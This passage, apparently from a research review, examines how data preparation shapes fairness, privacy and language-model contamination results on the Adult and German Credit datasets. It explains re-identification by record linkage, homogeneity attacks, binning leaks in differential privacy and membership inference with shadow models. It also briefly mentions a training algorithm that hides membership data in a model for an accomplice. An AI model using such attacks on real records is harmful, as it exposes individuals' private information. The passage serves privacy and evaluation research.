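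An author can do this without meaning to, because there is more reason to look for a mistake in the preparation when a new method fails on the first version of the data than when it works. Readers see only the final version, and the audit suggests that they often can't tell which version it was.

### Which changes does the evidence support?

There is strong evidence that data preparation affects scores, including on Adult and German Credit, where resampling, binning and the choice of columns can change the measured gaps.

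There is good evidence that data preparation changes how models rank on Bank Marketing, at least when researchers rank them by true positive rate. The evidence for Adult and German Credit is only indirect. On Adult, Friedler and colleagues' scores varied enough between splits of the data to make close rankings doubtful. Rankings on German Credit are probably even less stable, because the margins of error are larger than most differences between methods.

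There is much less evidence that data preparation reverses conclusions. The clearest case on Adult comes from Valentim and colleagues' experiments, where the simple intervention of deleting the sex column generally improved fairness but worsened it on one undersampled version of the dataset. But none of these studies shows that preparing Adult or German Credit in another reasonable way reverses a published comparison between two interventions by more than chance could explain.

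Large improvements are therefore more likely than small ones to persist when the data are prepared differently. An intervention that reduces Adult's demographic parity difference from 0.18 to 0.02 would probably still reduce it substantially under most preparations, but a 0.01 advantage over another method on one version of the data may not persist on another.

### What authors should report

Simson and colleagues ask authors to explain why they chose a dataset and to name the version, the label, the columns and the protected attributes. Authors should also publish the code that prepares the data, even if they publish the prepared table, because it can be hard to reconstruct how a table was made. If a method only works with two groups, they should say so and not present the limit as a way to simplify the notation.

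Friedler and colleagues recommend comparing methods on the same prepared data, reporting results for more than one reasonable preparation, and using a moderate number of random splits. They also advise against inventing new fairness measures that behave like existing ones, which would give authors more measures to choose from.

Computing time is hardly an obstacle with datasets this small. Cooper and colleagues' full procedure took between 25 and 84 minutes on a computing cluster for each type of model on Adult and German Credit, even though it used far more models than a normal comparison needs.

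A useful multiverse can also be much smaller than 61,440 combinations. On Adult, an author could keep or delete incomplete rows, keep or remove the relationship and marital status columns, and use exact or binned ages. With ten splits each, these eight versions need 80 runs per method. The author should choose the versions before seeing any results, then report how often the new method wins and by how much.

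Even this would not test the important choice of dataset. According to *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), studies that compare fairness methods often rely on a narrow set of datasets and don't explain how they chose them.

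## What do privacy results on Adult show?

Privacy researchers were using Adult by 2002, seven years before the first known fairness paper on it. They study how an organisation can release data about people, or a model trained on such data, without exposing anyone. Realistic test data are hard to find because a hospital, for example, can't publish its records just to let researchers attack them. Adult is already public, so a test attack does little further harm, and researchers can check each of the attack's guesses against the file. It contains personal details such as age, marital status and country of origin, and it comes with a prediction task that researchers can use to measure how useful the data remain after protection.

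Adult has no names, but most of its rows are unique. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* found 26,904 distinct rows in the training file after dropping the survey weight and the numeric copy of education. So at least 21,000 of the 32,561 people, about two thirds, have a combination of values that nobody else in the file has. Someone who knew enough about one of these people could find that person's row.

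### Making people match

*ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues) describes a famous case of this kind. Medical data on Massachusetts state employees had no names but included sex, date of birth and zip code. Voter registration records had the same three columns plus names, and matching the two files identified the governor's medical records. By one estimate, these three facts single out 87% of the US population.

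k-anonymity is meant to prevent such matches. Sweeney (2002) defines it as a requirement that each released record has the same values as at least k − 1 others in the columns that also appear in outside data. A publisher can meet it by generalising values, which means making them less specific, or by suppressing them, which means leaving them out.

Here are eight hypothetical people, no two of whom match on age and education:

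| Person | Age | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | High school | Low |
| 2 | 36 | Some college | Low |
| 3 | 31 | Bachelor's | High |
| 4 | 38 | Master's | Low |
| 5 | 44 | Master's | High |
| 6 | 58 | Bachelor's | High |
| 7 | 52 | High school | Low |
| 8 | 47 | Some college | Low |

Suppose the publisher replaces age with "under 40" or "40 and over", and education with "degree" or "no degree". Each person now matches one other, so the table is 2-anonymous. To make it 4-anonymous, the publisher can suppress one of the two columns. The last column of the next table shows how many incomes someone would get right by guessing the more common income in each group.

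| Columns released | Smallest group | Groups with only one income | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and education, two levels each | 2 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Education, two levels | 4 | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Age, two levels | 4 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 8 |

The last two releases are equally private by the definition, but the one with education is much better for predicting income than the one with age, which does no better than a constant predictor. The release with education also reveals that everyone without a degree has a low income.

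Generalising a number means binning it. Iyengar (2002), in *Transforming Data to Satisfy Privacy Constraints*, describes this as discretisation into intervals that don't overlap. As in fairness experiments, the choice of columns and boundaries determines the result, and here it affects both the privacy and the usefulness that a researcher measures.

### Intervals chosen for one purpose

Iyengar tested this on the 30,162 complete rows of Adult's training file. He kept income and eight other columns that he treated as identifying. He then used a genetic algorithm to search for the best way to group the values, which took 18 hours on a computer of the time. Rehman and colleagues later used a similar algorithm to choose columns.

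In one experiment, the search minimised the share of rows that were suppressed or whose income differed from the most common income in their group. A decision tree trained on the resulting tables had an error rate of 17.3% to 18.5% for k from 10 to 500, compared with 17.1% on the original columns. The constant predictor is wrong for 24.9% of these people, so the tree kept about four fifths of its advantage over that predictor even with the worst table.

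In a second experiment, the search didn't use income. It minimised a general measure of lost detail, which for a number is the width of its interval divided by the range of the whole column:

$$\frac{U_i - L_i}{U - L}$$

Ages in Adult run from 17 to 90, so an age interval from 20 to 40 has a loss of 20/73, or 0.27. The errors were much higher with these tables. From k = 200 upwards, the trees predicted a low income for everyone, so they misclassified every person with a high income.

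The first result therefore doesn't mean that anonymous data are nearly as good as the original in general. At k = 250, the table designed for predicting income had only two age groups, three levels of education and three kinds of marital status. It had lost type of employer, occupation, race, sex and country of origin, so a fairness researcher couldn't use it to compare men with women. The table was still useful for predicting income because a few coarse facts predict income in Adult fairly well, which needn't be true of a diagnosis in a medical file.

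The intervals also worked less well for people they weren't chosen for. When Iyengar applied them to Adult's test file, they did worse than intervals chosen for that file, mainly because he had to suppress more rows.

### Groups that share a secret

The people without degrees in the small example suffered what Machanavajjhala and colleagues call a homogeneity attack. An attacker who can't tell which of several rows belongs to a neighbour still learns the neighbour's income if all those rows list the same income.

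They looked for this weakness in Adult, treating age, sex, race, marital status and education as identifying. They generated every 6-anonymous table that would stop being 6-anonymous if any column were less coarse. The attack was possible on 8 of the 9 tables when income was the secret, and on 1 of the 12 when occupation was.

The label explains much of this difference. About 75% of the people in the complete rows have low incomes, so six people picked at random have about an 18% chance (0.75⁶) of all having low incomes. The most common occupation covers only 13% of people, so the chance that six random people share an occupation is below 1 in 20,000. The attack on income also reveals less than it seems to, because guessing "low" for everyone is already right about 75% of the time.

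Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity as a remedy, which requires each group to have a good mix of secret values. According to *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing* (Li and Li, 2009), the most widely used version requires that no value make up more than 1/ℓ of a group. Adult's income column can't satisfy this even for ℓ = 2, because half the people in every group would need to have high incomes, and only a quarter of the people in the dataset do.

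The choice of age intervals also affects privacy results. Adult has 12,291 people aged 31 to 40 but only 114 aged 81 to 90. If a publisher widens every age interval until the oldest people are in large enough groups, the groups in the middle of the age range become huge. Machanavajjhala and colleagues found 4-anonymous tables with more than 1,000 people per group on average.

### Is anonymised data worth releasing?

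A publisher could also delete the identifying columns instead of anonymising them. Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, asked whether anonymisation is any better. On Adult, a decision tree predicted income with 82.8% accuracy when it had age, sex and race, and 82.4% without them. Anonymising those three columns would be pointless for this task, because deleting them lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

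They therefore chose other tasks, including one in which age, sex and race were the identifying attributes and occupation was the sensitive one. The next table shows how often an attacker who knows a person's age, sex and race would guess their occupation correctly. The last column gives the average distance between the mix of occupations in a person's group and the mix in the whole dataset, where 0 means the attacker learns nothing from the group.

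| Release | Correct guesses | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 23.7% | 0.249 |
| k = 10 | 22.9% | 0.233 |
| k = 100 | 22.4% | 0.224 |
| k = 1,000 | 22.2% | 0.213 |
| ℓ = 10 | 17.3% | 0.122 |
| Identifying columns deleted | 13.3% | 0 |

Even groups of 1,000 barely hindered the attacker, because k-anonymity only limits how small a group can be. A large group of women can still have a very different mix of occupations from a large group of men. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that anonymisation has to make a table almost useless for data mining before it gives people even a little more privacy.

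Li and Li object that privacy and usefulness can't be compared in this way, because privacy has to hold for each individual, while usefulness adds up over everything researchers learn about a population. They also argue that the design of the comparison made its result predictable without an experiment. The researcher already had the other columns and so gained little from age, sex and race, while the attacker started with nothing and gained more.

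This is a good objection to comparing the two gains, but it doesn't affect the table above, which measures only what the attacker learns. The table's weakness is that at least some of the "disclosure" it measures is ordinary knowledge about the population. An attacker who knows that many women in Adult have clerical jobs will guess "clerical" even for a woman who never took part in the survey and has no record to protect. Brickell and Shmatikov also constructed an artificial table that anonymisation leaves both perfectly private and perfectly useful. How much usefulness is lost to anonymisation therefore depends on how the columns are related, so the results on Adult may not hold for other datasets.

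### Why private generators need bins

Differential privacy considers only what one person's record adds. It applies to procedures with some randomness in them. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two tables D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, including someone's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.05. With ε = 20, the limit is a factor of about 485 million, so the guarantee is extremely weak.

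Many organisations want to release a whole table rather than a single result, so researchers have built generators that produce artificial records. A common type selects combinations of columns, counts the people with each combination of values, adds random noise to the counts, and then draws artificial records that match the noisy counts. This type can only count people in categories, so numeric columns must first be divided into bins.

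The number of bins matters because the generator adds noise to each count separately. Suppose it counts Adult's 48,842 people by two numeric columns with 20 bins each. That makes 400 cells with 122 people each on average, and noise of about 10 people per cell does limited damage. With 250 bins per column, there are 62,500 cells with less than one person each on average, so the same noise is much larger than the average count.

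Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Discrete*, tested how binning affects the quality of synthetic data on Adult and two other UCI datasets, Gas and Wine. They combined six generators with four binning methods, using between 5 and 250 bins. They scored the synthetic data on how well it preserved individual columns and correlations, and on the accuracy of models trained on it. As the number of bins increased, quality first rose and then fell.

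At ε = 1, the best choice improved quality by 9% to 44% over a common default of 20 equally wide bins, depending on the generator. These figures are averages over the three datasets. The gain on Adult alone may be smaller, because only 6 of its 14 columns are numeric, while all the columns in the other two datasets are numeric.

Ganev and colleagues also propose a rule for the number of bins b in a table of n people:

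$$b = \frac{2\sqrt[3]{n}}{1 + e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

For a table of Adult's size, this gives about 53 bins at ε = 1 and 38 at ε = 0.1. On average, it did slightly better than any fixed number they tried.

Binning can also break the privacy guarantee. Software often places the bins between the lowest and highest values in a column. A person with an extreme value then determines the outer boundary, and artificial values near it reveal that this person was in the table. Ganev and colleagues tested this on the Wine dataset, using a record with values far above all the others. When the range came directly from the data, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether the record had been included. When a private procedure estimated the range, the attacker did little better than guessing in nearly every case.

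They didn't run this attack on Adult. It might well look less serious there, because the Census Bureau already capped the recorded values for capital gains, the column most likely to have extreme ones.

### Fairness methods on artificial people

Angelozzi and Arcolezi's July 2026 benchmark tests whether fairness interventions still work on models trained on such artificial data. It compares four set-ups: real or artificial training data, each with and without an intervention. It covers eight interventions, three types of model, two generators (AIM and MST), and twelve values of ε from 0.05 to 20, with 20 random seeds. The models always make their final predictions for real people.

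Two of the four datasets are income tasks with sex as the protected attribute:

| | Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47,621 | 16,337, all in Utah in 2018 |
| Income cut-off | $50,000 | $38,000, the median |
| Accuracy of the constant predictor | About 76% | About 50% |
| Values grouped for the generators | Five-year ages, 20-hour working weeks, continents | Six types of occupation |

The different cut-offs affect how the results look. If noise destroyed everything useful in the data, a model could still reach 76% accuracy on Adult by predicting that no one is a high earner, and its demographic parity and equal opportunity differences would be zero. On the Utah data, its accuracy would fall to about 50%. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also report the F1 score, which reveals when a model finds no high earners.

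The paper plots results for Adult and ACSIncome separately but reports averages only across all four datasets. The next table shows how adding an intervention to a model trained on AIM's synthetic data changed the gaps.

| Gap between groups | Average change | Comparisons in which it shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.119 | 72.6% |
| Demographic parity difference | −0.088 | 74.4% |
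| Difference in accuracy | +0.020 | 40.0% |

Methods that adjust a finished model's predictions did best. On a score that combines usefulness with the first two gaps, they beat data interventions in 73% of comparisons and training interventions in 79%. They had an advantage because they were tuned on data from real people whom the privacy guarantee didn't cover, but Angelozzi and Arcolezi found the same pattern when they repeated the test with private tuning data.

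The paper reports tiny p-values from about 21,000 comparisons, but the comparisons use only four datasets, one of them simulated. The p-values show that the average effect on these datasets isn't due to random seeds. They are much weaker evidence about the effect on other datasets.

Data preparation also affected which methods looked good. Feldman and colleagues' method, which matches each column's distribution across groups, achieved almost nothing. Angelozzi and Arcolezi blame this on their own uniform preparation, which didn't meet the method's assumptions. The 20-hour bins for working weeks are also coarse. If they run from 1 to 20, 21 to 40 and so on, someone who works 25 hours a week is in the same bin as someone who works 40. The benchmark doesn't compare different bins, so it can't show how much this mattered.

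The choice of generator made a large difference. With MST, interventions could still narrow the gaps, but even at ε = 20 the models were much less useful than those trained on real data.

### Was this person in the training data?

An organisation may release a trained model but keep the table private. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses the model's predictions to try to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues developed a well-known version in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains "shadow" models that imitate the target. Since the attacker knows who was in the shadow models' training data, they can train another model to learn how predictions for those people differ from predictions for others.

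The attack usually fails on Adult. *ML-Leaks* (2018) reports a precision of about 0.5, meaning that about half of the people the attack identified as members were members. If half of the people tested are members, random guessing would achieve the same precision. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the precision was 0.95.

*ML-Leaks* links this to overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training data than on new data. On Adult, the difference in accuracy was only 2 percentage points. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) makes the link mathematically precise in many settings, and a very simple attack shows the idea. The attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's prediction is right. If half of the people tested are members, the share of correct guesses is

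$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

A model with 87% accuracy in training and 85% in testing gives the attacker 51% correct guesses. One with 100% and 60% gives 70%.

Models trained on Adult are unlikely to overfit, because the dataset has tens of thousands of rows, few columns and many similar people. Having only two classes also limits what a model's output reveals. The two probabilities for each person add up to 1, so an attacker sees only one independent number, compared with 99 for a task with 100 classes. A model can therefore look safe on Adult because the task is simple, even if the same training method would leak a lot of private information on other datasets.

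An attack that does poorly on average can still expose some people. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) first searched for unusually vulnerable records and then attacked only those. With a strict threshold, its precision on Adult was 74%, although the models weren't overfitted. For models trained on Google's platform, it selected 7 of 20,000 records. If an attacker were always right about those seven and guessed at random for the rest, the overall accuracy would be 50.02%. Li and Li similarly say that the worst case matters more than the average for anonymised tables.

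A model can leak information about which records were in its training data even if it doesn't overfit. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* describes a training algorithm designed to hide this information in the model, where an accomplice can read it.

### From a survey to a hospital

A successful attack on Adult is strong evidence of privacy risk in other datasets, because the same method is likely to work at least as well on data with more columns and rarer values. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that one attacker, whose success is usually measured as an average, couldn't exploit a simple table.

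A differential privacy guarantee holds for hospital records as well as for Adult if the proof and the software, including the part that sets the bins, are correct. An experiment on Adult can reveal a mistake in the software and measure how useful the protected data are for predicting income. That usefulness may not carry over to datasets with more columns. Iyengar used eight identifying columns, and generators of the kind that Ganev and colleagues tested work best on tables with fewer than 32 columns. A medical file can have hundreds, and the more columns it has, the fewer patients share the same combination of values.

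The harm also differs, because finding someone in the training data of a model for HIV patients reveals a diagnosis, while finding someone in Adult reveals that they answered a household survey in 1994. A hospital would need to test a release privately on its own records and direct the attacks at its most unusual patients.

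## Can language models be tested on tables they have already seen?

Researchers who train a model only on Adult's training file know that the test file is new to it. They can't assume this about a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of web text. Both datasets have been on the web as plain text, with their labels, since the 1990s. The model's training data may therefore include Adult's test rows and their labels, a problem researchers call contamination.

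To classify a person, researchers write the row out as text, such as "Age = 30, WorkClass = Private", and ask the language model for the person's income. They often add some labelled rows as examples. A correct answer may come from those examples or from general knowledge, such as the fact that managers usually earn more than cleaners. If it comes from a memorised row instead, it doesn't show how well the model would do on new people.

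Few researchers have checked whether language models saw the test tables during training. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviewed five papers that evaluate language models on public tables and found no contamination analysis in any of them. The datasets used to evaluate TabLLM, a well-known method for applying language models to tables, include both Adult and German Credit.

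### Four tests for memorised rows

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced. They used four tests:

- In the header test, the model gets the top of the file and has to continue it.
- In the row completion test, it gets several consecutive rows from a random place and has to produce the next one.
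- In the feature completion test, it gets one row without a nearly unique value, such as a passenger's name, and has to supply that value.
- In the first token test, it only has to produce the beginning of the next row.

The table gives GPT-4's results on two of these tests. The ACSIncome data are from 2022, after the original GPT-4's training data cutoff.

| Dataset | Rows completed | Missing values completed |
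|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | 125 of 136 | No suitable column |
| Wine | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| ACSIncome | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

GPT-4 passed the header test on all six older datasets. On Adult it reproduced seven rows exactly, probably because the top of the file appears in so many online tutorials, but it showed no sign of having memorised rows further down. When asked to fill in a missing survey weight, it never gave the right value. It produced the correct beginning of the next row 27% of the time, compared with 26% for the best simple prediction.

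These tests can prove memorisation but can't rule it out, since a model may retain rows that a particular prompt doesn't lead it to reproduce. GPT-4 also reproduced Adult's column names and categories, and the artificial rows it generated had correlations similar to those in the real data.

Bordt and colleagues didn't test German Credit. The four datasets whose rows GPT-4 could complete have fewer than 1,000 rows each, while California Housing has 20,640 and Adult has 48,842. German Credit has 1,000 rows, which is much closer to the size of the memorised datasets, so GPT-4 may have memorised its rows even though it seems not to have memorised Adult's.

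### What happens when the table is disguised

Bordt and colleagues then asked the models to classify rows, with 20 labelled examples in each prompt. They presented each dataset in four versions. The first was the original data. In the second, they changed digits by about 1% and replaced names and other identifiers. The third, reworded version also had new column names and categories, such as "USA" for "United-States", and the prompt no longer named the dataset. In the fourth, they replaced all names with codes and put the numbers on a standard scale. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

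| Dataset | Original | Digits changed | Reworded | Codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| ACSIncome | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% |

Across the five older datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 6 points between the original and reworded versions. Titanic accounted for half of that drop, and its original score was far above logistic regression's 79%. Without the reworded versions, a researcher might have concluded that GPT-4 was better at this task than an ordinary classifier.

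The effect on Adult is smaller and harder to interpret. Changing the digits made no difference, although it altered the survey weight, the value that best identifies a particular row. This fits the finding that GPT-4 couldn't complete rows. Rewording lowered GPT-4's score by 2 points, and those of GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B by between 3 and 5. The models may have relied on familiarity with the dataset, or the new wording may have been less clear. Even 2 points matter, because GPT-4's original score was only 5 points above the constant predictor's 76%.

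GPT-4 did much worse than the constant predictor on Adult when it was given only codes. It relied on the meanings of words, so errors in German Credit's original key create a problem for it that ordinary classifiers don't have. A researcher who writes out the rows using that key will describe 394 borrowers with well-funded accounts or regular salaries as having no checking account.

That error could also be used to test for contamination. If a language model given no examples predicted that people described as having no checking account were the safest borrowers, it would probably be drawing on the dataset or on text about it, since common sense suggests the opposite.

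### Do newer models still retain Adult?

In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) repeated the four tests on six open models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-OSS from 2025. Every model scored zero on the row, feature and first token tests for Adult. The zeros on the first token test are suspicious because, by Bordt and colleagues' baseline, a model could get about a quarter of the first tokens right without any memory of the file. The scoring program may have rejected the format of the answers.

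Silvestri and colleagues also designed a multiple-choice test. They hid about a fifth of a row's columns and offered five possible sets of values, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They repeated the test on altered versions of Adult. The table shows the results for three of the six models in this test.

| Version of Adult | Mistral 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 44% | 65% | 72% |
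| Each column sampled separately | 32% | 55% | 57% |
| Values exchanged within columns | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Names replaced by codes | 19% | 13% | 19% |

In this test, a model counts as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real rows. All six models met this standard on Adult, and the larger ones scored higher.

I don't think this standard is strict enough to show contamination. One of the paper's sample questions describes a 67-hour-a-week worker with a professional degree and a high income. The correct option is a 39-year-old professional, and three of the four wrong ones are in farming or fishing. Someone who had never heard of Adult could answer it. In the paper's detailed results, no model did significantly better on Adult than a baseline that uses only how common each value is. On Titanic, four of the six models beat a baseline of this kind, which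 is stronger evidence of contamination.

*Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* (Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen, 2025) also presents tests of knowledge and memorisation for a wide range of models. Silvestri and colleagues object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer and doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. But Silvestri and colleagues don't estimate how much contamination raises a model's accuracy either, and they didn't test German Credit. Larger models usually memorise more, so the strongest models of 2026 may retain more of Adult than any of the models in these studies.

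### Language models against older fairness methods

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues compared eight established fairness interventions with eight that change a language model's prompt, mostly by choosing which labelled examples to include. They applied the established interventions to four ordinary types of model and the prompt methods to GPT-4o-mini.

Their "Credit" dataset is UCI's Default of Credit Card Clients, not German Credit. The link and the 30,000 rows match that dataset, but the reference list dates it to 1994, the year UCI received German Credit. The table averages results across the eight interventions of each kind.

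| Dataset and protected attribute | Accuracy, older methods | Accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Demographic parity difference, older methods | Demographic parity difference, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 83.4% | 78.5% | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| Adult, race | about 84% | 79.0% | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.4% | 61.4% | 0.127 | 0.131 |
| COMPAS, race | 64.0% | 59.0% | 0.116 | 0.389 |
| Card default, sex | 81.0% | 66.9% | 0.012 | 0.037 |
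| Card default, age | 80.8% | 67.5% | 0.035 | 0.068 |

The older methods were significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance and 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness. The large difference in accuracy on card defaults is partly due to how readily each model predicts default. About 78% of customers didn't default, so always predicting no default would have been more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. When defaulters and non-defaulters are weighted equally, accuracy in the comparison by sex was almost the same, at 63.7% for the older methods and 62.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

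Li and colleagues also ran four stronger models on Adult: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. With sex as the protected attribute, their average accuracy was 76.6% and their average gap 0.210, both worse than GPT-4o-mini's. These averages include a method that deliberately puts wrong labels on some examples. In the comparison by race, that method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 83.4% with no examples to 53.6%. The best prompt method, which searches for good examples, did much better than average, reaching 81.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.088 between the sexes with GPT-4o-mini.

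The study doesn't test for memorisation. It mentions data leakage only as a threat to validity, arguing that leakage would favour the language models, which performed worse anyway. This argument works well for accuracy but not for demographic parity, because a model that had memorised every label in Adult would reproduce the labels' own gap of about 0.2 between men and women. Leakage could therefore make a language model look more accurate but less fair by that measure.

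Li and colleagues attribute the better results that earlier papers reported for language models to their test samples, which had equal numbers of people in each combination of group and label. On 512 people chosen this way from Adult, the average demographic parity difference between the sexes was 0.074, compared with 0.162 on 512 people chosen at random. The equal opportunity difference hardly changed (0.093 and 0.089). This is expected because balancing the test set removes the gap in base rates without changing how the model treats high earners.

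The equal opportunity difference by race also rose, from 0.090 to 0.172, but that result is much less certain because a random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about a dozen non-white high earners.

Training the language models further on all the training rows, instead of showing them 16 examples, raised their accuracy on Adult to 87.1%. Bordt and colleagues got 87% from boosted decision trees, which are not trained on web text. The similar accuracy gives no reason to suspect that the language models memorized the test labels, but it also shows little benefit from using language models.

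### Training only on artificial tables

Developers train a tabular foundation model on a large number of tables instead of web text. It can then predict the missing labels in a new, partly labelled table without further training. If all the training tables are artificial, the model can't have memorised Adult or German Credit.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, used 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows and six columns. For each table they picked a column at random to act as the protected attribute. Their model, FairTFM, has one output for the label and another for the protected attribute, and its training objective is

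$$L = CE(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \, CE(\hat{s}, s)$$

where y is the label, s is the protected attribute and CE is a penalty for wrong predictions. The second output learns to predict the protected attribute, but the training reverses its signal before it reaches the rest of the network. The rest of the network therefore learns to hide that attribute, and a larger λ makes it do so more strongly.

Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM mainly on tasks from the American Community Survey, but also on 12 tasks from six other datasets, including three from Adult, two from German Credit and one from COMPAS. The paper reports only averages over all 12 tasks, not results for each dataset. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen favourable case above a randomly chosen unfavourable one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

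| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no intervention | 79.3% | 0.828 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| XGBoost, no intervention | 78.0% | 0.803 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 75.2% | 0.803 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 73.4% | 0.780 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 70.8% | 0.737 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

With λ = 0.7, FairTFM halved XGBoost's demographic parity difference but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. These results are averages, so they don't show how close FairTFM came to a constant predictor on Adult or German Credit.

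The smallest gaps in the table may also be wrong. The paper reports a demographic parity difference of 0.011 for λ = 25, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Twelve tasks with three random seeds each give 36 gaps. If none is negative and their average is 0.011, their standard deviation can be at most about 0.07. Either the table contains an error or positive and negative gaps cancelled out in the average, which would make the model look fairer than it is.

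Some tabular foundation models lack this protection against memorisation because their developers train them on real tables. Capano and Böhler propose a test for such models in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026). They remove all useful patterns from the labelled rows given to the model, so any accuracy above chance must come from its training.

Training on artificial tables also doesn't fix the faults in the test data. Kenfack and colleagues use gender as a protected attribute on German Credit, although the file doesn't reliably record it, so one of their 12 tasks doesn't compare men with women. On Adult, FairTFM still predicts a label that for many married people probably reflects a couple's joint income.

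## Do the findings hold on other datasets?

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome and four related tasks so that researchers could repeat experiments done on Adult with newer and much larger datasets. The tasks use data from the American Community Survey, a mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The free software package folktables prepares each task for all 50 states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018, so each task has 255 local versions as well as national ones.

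### The census tasks

The table gives the size of each task in 2018 and the accuracy of three predictors.

| Task | What the model predicts | People | Constant predictor | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
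| ACSEmployment | Having a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

ACSIncome fixes some of Adult's worst faults. Its label is based on each person's own total income rather than a tax figure that may belong to a couple. Husbands and wives share one value in the relationship column, so the column no longer reveals a married person's sex. ACSIncome also has no column for capital gains.

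The $50,000 cut-off is also less extreme than in Adult, because incomes in dollars rose between 1994 and 2018. About 37% of people in ACSIncome are above it. The boosted trees are almost 17 points more accurate than the constant predictor, compared with about nine points for a logistic regression on Adult. An intervention that pushes a model towards giving everyone the same prediction therefore loses more accuracy on ACSIncome. On ACSMobility, by contrast, logistic regression is only 0.1 points more accurate than the constant predictor, so a small gap between groups is very weak evidence about the method that produced it.

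### One intervention in fifty states

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees separately on each state's ACSIncome data and applied the three interventions they had used on Adult. They measured the demographic parity difference between White and Black people. Learning fair representations cut this gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the finished model's predictions to reach parity lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others.

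Part of this variation in lost accuracy arises because the number of errors that parity requires depends on the size of the smaller group. If the gap in base rates is 20 points, even a perfect predictor has to misclassify 0.4% of people to achieve parity in a state where 2% of workers are Black, and 5% in a state where 25% are. A paper that tested the method only in the first state could report that parity barely reduces accuracy.

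The choice between one national model and separate state models also matters. The next table compares them on ACSIncome. A negative gap means that Black people received slightly more favourable predictions.

| Intervention | Accuracy, national model | Gap, national model | Accuracy, state models | Gap, state models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 0.177 | 82.8% | 0.169 |
| Learning fair representations | 78.7% | 0.166 | 79.4% | 0.140 |
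| Adjusting predictions | 79.2% | 0.003 | 80.2% | −0.006 |

Adjusting predictions state by state gave better accuracy than adjusting them nationally because each state had its own model. The adjustment itself lowered accuracy by about the same amount either way (2.5 and 2.6 points). Learning fair representations did badly, lowering the national model's accuracy by 3 points to narrow the gap by about 1 point. This may be partly due to its settings, which Ding and colleagues took from a tutorial for Adult.

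A model can also lose its fairness when used in another place. Ding and colleagues tested models trained in one state on data from the other 49. Accuracy and the gap between groups changed unpredictably, in either direction, and models adjusted to reach parity in the original state often missed it in others. The adjustment balances the rates for one state's mix of jobs, ages and education levels, and other states have different mixes.

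Results varied less over time. National models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate each year up to 2018, but their gaps hardly changed, with or without an intervention. However, the period was short and included no recession, so this doesn't show that a model trained on 1994 data would have kept the same gap.

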